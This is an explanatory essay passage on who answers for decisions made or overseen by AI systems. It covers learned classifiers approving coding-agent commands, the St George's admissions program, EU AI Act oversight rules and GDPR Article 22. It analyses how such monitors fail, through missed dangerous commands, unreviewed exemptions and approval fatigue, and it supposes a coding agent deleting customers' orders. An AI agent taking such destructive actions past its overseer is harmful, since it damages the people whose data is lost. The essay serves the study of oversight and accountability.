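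A model can't take the blame for a decision, because it can't pay compensation or lose its job. A company can retrain or withdraw the model, which may fix the fault but gives the injured person nobody to hold to account. But the company itself can pay and apologize. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

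A model is easy to correct, because one edit to its instructions can affect every later decision. But someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to act. An internal review at St George's noticed the program's rules about names and places of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. Many of the staff didn't know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

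### The responsibility gap

Blame is harder to assign when nobody wrote the rule that caused the harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and had enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for design faults and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair, and nobody else is left to hold responsible. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close.

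St George's had no such gap, because Franglen wrote the rules and knew them. Suppose instead that a classifier lets a coding agent delete everything in a folder of customers' orders. The developer trained the classifier to block such deletions, the company tested it, and the programmer only asked for a cleanup. None of them chose or foresaw this approval.

They could still have foreseen roughly how many such mistakes there would be. If 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of them, whoever deploys it should expect about 11 dangerous approvals. Similarly, a trucking company can't predict its next accident, but it knows there will be some and can fairly answer for them. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) supports this view by describing automated systems as working in partnerships that people start, supervise and can stop, so responsibility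 belongs with those people.

This reply is weaker when the person held responsible never made a choice. Anthropic, for example, switched auto mode on by default in Claude Code, so it made the choice for users who never looked at the settings. The reply also requires that someone has measured the miss rate on realistic cases, and the published figures for auto mode differ widely.

People can also take responsibility without being at fault, as Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). A company could promise in advance to explain, apologize and pay for whatever its overseer lets through, so that victims have someone to turn to. But this kind of responsibility doesn't justify punishment, which some victims will want. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warns that when people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, they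 may pick a scapegoat.

### Blaming the nearest person

M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator tends to become the scapegoat when an automated system fails, protecting the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from a crash.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert in a car that usually drove itself. Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was in control.

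When the overseer is a learned classifier, the person closest to a decision may be a programmer who has to approve commands manually again after the classifier has blocked three in a row. By then the session is probably in an unusual state, and the programmer may not have been following it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

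### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for keeping people responsible for what a system does:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognizes that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

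Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A user who clicks "approve" without reading contributes nothing to tracking, because they would have approved a dangerous command too. A classifier that blocks the deletion of a branch when a colleague is using it, and allows it otherwise, tracks the user's reasons better. This works only if the classifier's input shows that the colleague is using the branch.

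An accurate copy of human decisions can still fail at tracking. Franglen's program copied the assessors' decisions, including a habit that the school couldn't have defended in public. Tracing was also weak, because it rested almost entirely on Franglen, and many of the people who relied on the program's scores didn't understand where they came from. The commission advised that everyone taking part in selection by computer is responsible for finding out what the program contains.

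Both conditions leave a lot unspecified. Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons the overseer should follow if the programmer wants a tidy repository and the colleague wants to keep the branch. A company could claim to satisfy tracing by giving someone a day's training and a job title. Even the developers of a large model can't predict each of its verdicts, so the person in charge can at best know which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. How well anyone can satisfy tracing therefore depends on how well the model has been tested.

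### What EU law requires

Philosophers can leave the standard vague, but a company has to know what the law demands. Four EU rules matter most here. Three are in the AI Act and one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
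| AI Act, Article 26 | The organization using the system must assign capable people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | That organization must explain the AI's role in a decision to a person it seriously affects | August 2, 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organizations may make significant decisions about people by purely automated means only in certain cases | May 25, 2018 |

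The oversight rules in the AI Act were due to start applying in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now start applying in 2027 for listed uses such as admissions, hiring and credit scoring, and in 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

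A learned overseer can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the system must enable these people to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require them to approve every decision, because the oversight only has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A model could therefore check each decision while people supervise it, if they can tell when the model is going wrong.

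The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it, and a model couldn't replace either of them. Police and border control may be exempt from the two-person requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. An organization that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A learned overseer could flag such a risk, but it can't take over these duties.

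The overseer may itself be a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Suppose a model stops an AI-controlled infusion pump from giving dangerous doses. If the pump needs an outside safety assessment, the law would probably treat the model as high-risk too, and people would have to be able to oversee it. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside the high-risk categories, so companies are free to let a classifier approve the agents' commands.

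The AI Act might not cover Franglen's program either. The Act lists admissions as high-risk, but its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

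The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid responsibility for automated decisions. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, after a woman was refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision, but banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the bank wouldn't have been able to.

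A company can't rely on a person who approves whatever a model recommends to keep a decision from being solely automated. If one model refuses a loan and a second model reviews the refusal, the decision is still solely automated, however rarely the second model is wrong. The bank may be allowed to do this, but if it relies on a contract or consent to justify it, it needs a person available for anyone who asks.

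In February 2025 the court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be acceptable. This is easy to do with a model, because someone can change one fact and run the case again. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards might not satisfy the ruling, since it may not describe what actually produced the verdict.

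The European Commission's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organization that made the decision owes this explanation, even if a model drafts it. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone Article 86. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so it may be of little use before then.

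In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies automate decisions necessary for a contract even when a person could make them. The proposal is part of a larger package. Member states agreed on their position on the package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The current Article 22 stays in force until they finish.

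### If human oversight is often a formality

These rules assume that a human overseer improves decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often can't do what such rules expect. Green compared 41 policies with the research on how people use algorithms. People tend to defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green thinks the policies can then do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and later blame that person for missing them.

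The evidence on approval fatigue supports the same view. If people approve nearly everything, a model that replaces them would miss few mistakes they would have caught, and might catch many more. Someone could conclude that the law should stop requiring overseers to be natural persons and accept whichever overseer catches the most mistakes.

Green instead concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. This moves the burden from the individual overseer to the agency. Learned overseers have an advantage here, because testers can run them through thousands of planted cases before anyone relies on them. But even if a model passed, somebody would still have to hear complaints and answer for mistakes.

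The events at St George's mostly support Green. Some staff found the problem because they became worried about the pattern of who was getting in and looked at the program's rules. Inspecting the rules didn't help much while the school was judging itself, and the case moved forward only when Burke and Collier went to an outside body with legal powers. It also took years. If 60 applicants missed out on an interview each year from 1982 to 1986, the total was about 300 by the time of the complaint.

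People can still be useful overseers even if Green's argument is right. In the study of bail decisions, a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Someone who adds nothing by approving prompts all day might be good at handling a few complaints a week, with time to ask questions and the power to reverse a decision. It would make sense for many organizations to move people from routine approval to handling complaints. Removing them altogether would save more money, but complaints might then reach nobody who can act on them.

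### Assigning responsibility in advance

Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight doesn't arise incidentally, and that an organization has to designate particular people for it and train them. Answering for a learned overseer needs the same preparation. One named person should own it, with the authority to switch it off and enough time to study its results. The owner doesn't have to take the blame for everything. An organization can agree beforehand who answers for each kind of failure, based on who could have prevented it. For a coding agent, the list might look like this:

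| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The written policy allowed the command | Whoever approved the policy |
| The policy forbade the command, but the model allowed it | Whoever chose and tested the model, or its developer if the published tests were misleading |
| No model reviewed the action because a setting exempted it | Whoever chose the exemption |
| A person approved the command from a prompt that hid the danger | Whoever designed the prompt |
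| The user understood the risk and asked for the command anyway | The user |

Exemptions are easy to forget, but in the test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, they let many dangerous actions through without review.

The owner also needs someone else to check the work. Franglen wrote the program, tested it and vouched for it when his colleagues asked questions. The commission recommended that no single person have sole responsibility for any stage of selection.

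A useful log lets someone reconstruct the decision. It should contain the action, everything the overseer received, the versions of the model and the policy, and the verdict with its stated reason. The verdict alone won't show whether the overseer ignored a warning or never received it.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may not be long enough. Suppose again that an overseer makes a new kind of error 100 times a day and that ten random audits a day take 1,000 days to find it. A company that deletes its logs after six months would then have records of only about 18,000 of the 100,000 errors, so it couldn't identify most of the people affected. Keeping all logs for longer is also risky, because they may contain passwords and personal data.

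Finding discrimination takes information that an organization may have avoided collecting. The commission wanted the application form to ask about racial origin so that schools could compare acceptance rates, and Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. The AI Act's 2026 amendments address the same problem by letting organizations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. But nobody has to check for bias in cases where only this new permission applies.

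An appeal should reach a person who can reverse the decision and will look at facts the model didn't have. Appeals show where the overseer goes wrong, but they come mostly from people whose requests it refused. If the organization relaxes a rule after each successful appeal and seldom hears about wrongful approvals, the overseer will gradually become too lenient. Audits of approvals can correct for this. The organization also needs a way to tell outsiders when an approval has harmed them, since they won't otherwise know to appeal.

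Someone also has to answer for the written policy, which may have several authors if users and companies can edit the developer's default rules. A dated record of each change, with the editor's name and reason, would show whose rule was in force when something went wrong. Whoever changes a rule should first test the change on a fixed set of cases, because an edit meant to allow one harmless command may also allow dangerous ones. At St George's, the reviewers accepted Franglen's word that the rules about names and birthplaces hardly mattered. They could have rerun one year's applications without those rules and counted how many more women and applicants with non-European names got an interview.
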